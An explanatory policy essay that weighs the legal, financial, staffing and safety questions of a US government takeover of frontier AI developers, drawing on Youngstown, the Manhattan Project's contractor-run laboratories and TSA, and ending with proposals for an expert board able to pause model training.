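A president who tried to bring AI development into government without Congress would also face a question of legal authority. In April 1952, steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed in place under federal orders. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no power to do this, because no statute authorized it. Congress had considered giving presidents this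 power in 1947 and decided against it.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the usual guide to such cases. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. The DPA still included a requisition power in 1952, but the government told the court that the procedure was too slow for the emergency. Congress let the power lapse the following year. A president who seized an AI developer on his own authority would therefore probably fall near Jackson's weakest category.

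Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, a president can still take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but must pay fair compensation. The provision covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use. It suits ammunition much better than an AI model that millions of people use over the internet, though a determined administration might try to use it against an AI developer.

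*Youngstown* may also protect an AI company less well than it protected the steelmakers. The court ruled less than eight weeks after the seizure, and the owners got their mills back. If officials seized an AI company and copied a model's weights before a court ruled, a judge could order them to delete the copy but could hardly check every federal computer or undo what researchers had learned from it.

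New legislation would be the safest route, and it could follow an American precedent. In 1916 Congress authorized the president to take control of transport systems in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used the law to take over the railways in December 1917. The owners kept their property and received compensation based on their earlier earnings, and the government returned the railways in 1920. A law on AI could likewise provide for temporary control, a formula for payment and a date for returning control to the owners.

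### Laboratories that the state owns and contractors run

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, an arrangement partway between a federal workforce like TSA's and a private company. The government owns the site, equipment and results, and pays an outside organization to hire the staff and manage the work.

| Wartime site | Work | Operator |
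|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Bomb design | University of California |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium production | DuPont |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Uranium enrichment with magnets | Tennessee Eastman |
| K-25, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Uranium enrichment by gas diffusion | Union Carbide |

In the Manhattan Project, the US government owned the land, the factories, the uranium and plutonium, and the bombs, and it hired companies for engineering and management. DuPont took the Hanford contract for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, partly because it did not want a reputation for profiting from war. No atomic bomb industry existed, so the government did not have to buy out any companies. A government that wanted to run frontier AI development in 2026 would face an industry that private owners had already built and investors valued very highly.

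The arrangement outlasted the war. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the wartime sites in 1947. The Department of Energy now has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them.

For AI, the state could own a data centre and the models trained there, and pay a developer or university to employ the researchers. The researchers would not be civil servants, so their employer could pay them far more than a federal agency could. The state could also replace a bad operator without stopping the work. After security and management failures at Los Alamos, the University of California had to compete for its contract to run the laboratory for the first time. In 2006 a partnership that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over, and most of the staff stayed.

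Airports already have something similar in the Screening Partnership Program, where private screeners use TSA's equipment and follow its rules. But a government would depend more on an AI contractor's judgment, and need more experts of its own to supervise the work, because it cannot write step-by-step instructions for inventing a better model as TSA can for screening.

State ownership did not keep the atomic bomb secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave its design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A government laboratory might still protect model weights better than a company does, but a single site holding the country's best models would be the obvious target.

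### How far the airport comparison holds

| | TSA | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the companies involved | The government bought none | OpenAI: $852 billion in March 2026. Anthropic: $380 billion in February 2026 |
| Spending | A little over $11 billion a year | OpenAI: more than $1.4 trillion promised for data centres over several years |
| Pay | Roughly $50,000 a year for a screener | OpenAI: stock awards averaging about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 |

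Capital cost makes a takeover harder. At those valuations, buying OpenAI and Anthropic would cost more than a century of TSA budgets, and that excludes Google, Meta and xAI. The government would also have to deal with OpenAI's commitments to its suppliers. The table gives the figure for these from Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. Congress could reduce the upfront cost by renting the companies' services or building a government laboratory, though the government would still need the chips and electricity.

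The staff are an even bigger obstacle, because the government could not compel a company's researchers to work after buying it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Pay is also a problem. The average stock award in the table, which the Wall Street Journal reported around the end of 2025, is some 30 times a screener's salary, and most civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000. A contractor-run laboratory could close part of the pay gap, but it could not offer shares that might multiply in value.

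Some researchers would work for the state out of conviction, as many physicists did during the Second World War. A national project could also leave researchers with few other places in the country to do the same work. But security rules would exclude many others. Airports lost experienced screeners because of ATSA's citizenship rule, but TSA could train replacements in a few weeks. A similar rule at a frontier laboratory would exclude foreign researchers who might take years to replace. The June export order briefly had this effect at Anthropic because it covered the company's foreign staff.

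The speed of AI development makes a government takeover less useful. TSA spent a year replacing the screeners, and checkpoints did much the same job at the end of that year as at the start. In 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about five months. If a transfer disrupted research for a year, the state could own models that its competitors had overtaken. People who want AI development to slow down would see this delay as an advantage.

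Unlike an airport checkpoint, an AI model can be copied, so a government that obtains its weights can run it without the company. Grogan argues that this gives a state more lasting control than a contract, because the supplier cannot withdraw a copy the government already holds. A government that needs a model only for its own work may therefore have little reason to buy the developer. But copying also makes a state monopoly hard to keep, because thieves can copy the weights too, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has already published.

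Foreign rivals also make a takeover less useful. Congress could change screening at every American airport with one law, but it has no authority over developers in China. Grogan notes that by early 2026 most of the leading open reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, came from Chinese institutions. Nationalizing American developers would not affect those models. It might help the United States negotiate limits with China, because the government could then promise that all American development would stop. But it might also convince China that the United States had begun a military program.

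The owners of AI developers would probably resist harder than the airlines did. Screening earned the airlines nothing, and they had just received a rescue package when Congress took screening away from them. Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of the two companies' value belongs to other powerful companies. Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone was worth $60.6 billion in February 2026, according to Grogan. At Google, AI development is part of a much larger business, so the government would first have to separate it from the rest, as Sanders's bill proposes.

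Resistance could weaken if the companies ran out of money. Railtrack's owners lost control after the company could not pay its debts, and a developer unable to meet its data centre commitments might welcome public capital. A financial collapse seems a more plausible route to public ownership than a safety disaster, since it would lower the price and make the owners willing to sell. The government would also be tempted to treat its ownership as temporary, as Britain did with the Royal Bank of Scotland.

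### Adam Thierer's objections

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, a free-market analyst, rejects every form of public ownership. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and shareholdings or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization, and thinks both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

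Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work. Competing companies find out by trying them, and customers abandon the failures. A government that owned AI companies would have to decide which firms to support, which methods to develop and which uses to allow. Officials would favour the companies they owned and the methods they already understood. Thierer also fears for free speech, since the state would control systems that people use to find information and express themselves. He would instead use broad taxes or general regulations to share wealth or reduce risk.

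The same worry about innovation appears in the model of Hart and colleagues, where a public manager gains too little from a good idea. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that the Soviet economy grew quickly at first but stagnated when it could not adapt to new technology. The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* blames the Atomic Energy Commission for putting weapons ahead of cheap nuclear electricity. According to the extract published by OODA Loop, electricity might otherwise have become almost free. That claim is doubtful, because nuclear plants are expensive to build whoever owns them.

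Supporters of public ownership can reply that frontier AI is hardly an open market, since only a handful of companies can afford to compete. Frey worries about concentration in large technology companies as well as in the state. Government has also produced major inventions when it had a clear goal and enough money. The Manhattan Project took about three years, and the Defense Department paid for the network that grew into the internet. These successes show that public research can be fast, but not that it stays fast for decades or chooses well among many possible products.

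Thierer also treats very different arrangements as the same. Full ownership would require officials to choose a company's research methods, but a 5 percent stake with no special rights would not. His objection is still relevant to small stakes, because a government that profits from one developer might favour it over competitors. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, from the technology industry association NetChoice, also opposes any public stake, but NetChoice's members have an interest in keeping the shares.

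People who fear a catastrophe reply that slowing innovation may be a reason to nationalize. The competition Thierer values could lead companies to develop dangerous abilities faster than anyone can control them. This disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If the risk is small, nationalization would sacrifice large benefits for little safety. If the risk is large, a state monopoly should be compared with the general rules Thierer prefers, which could also slow companies down without making the state their owner.

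### One project's effect on safety and power

A single project could be safer because it would end the race between American companies. A company that pauses today may lose customers and staff to a competitor, but a project with no domestic competitor could spend longer on testing. It could also be more secure, because from the start it would have the government help that companies probably need to protect themselves against foreign spies.

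Barnett and Scher rate the risks of such a project against the present approach, in which government regulates lightly, and against their own preference:

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

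These are the two researchers' judgments, not measurements, but they show what the disagreement is about. A national project would keep dangerous models away from criminals. It would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it raced against China as hard as companies now race against each other. It would also give one government a technology that other governments might go to war to stop.

Suppose five companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a year, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096), so replacing them with a single project would be safer if the project's annual risk was below that. This threshold is nearly five times the risk of any one company, but a project that moved faster, used more computing power and faced less outside criticism could exceed it. The threshold would also be lower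 if the companies tended to make the same mistakes, because the chance of at least one disaster among them would be smaller.

The other objection is that a government project would give the president too much power. Today a president who wants to misuse a frontier model needs the cooperation of a private company, which can refuse, as Anthropic did. The leaders of a government project would not be free to refuse a lawful order. Ackerman would answer that a few executives already hold this power and that voters cannot remove them. Voters can remove a president, but only every four years, and an administration with exclusive control of the most capable models might use them to make itself harder to remove.

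A state that builds models would also have to judge whether its own work was safe. The Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics accused it of neglecting safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress has never split TSA in a similar way.

Hastings-Woodhouse's main remedy is a board of technical experts that Congress would give legal authority to approve or stop the training of new models. A team separate from the managers would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and staff could report dangers through a protected channel and order an emergency pause. As a precedent for fast warnings, she cites a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House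 from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Fast warnings help only if the people who receive them are willing to stop. A president who believed China was months from a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to overrule the board or replace its members. Congress could protect the members with fixed terms and require the board to report directly to legislators, but legislators would also need enough security clearance and technical help to understand its reports. A public evaluator outside the project would add another check if it did not answer to the officials in charge of building the models.
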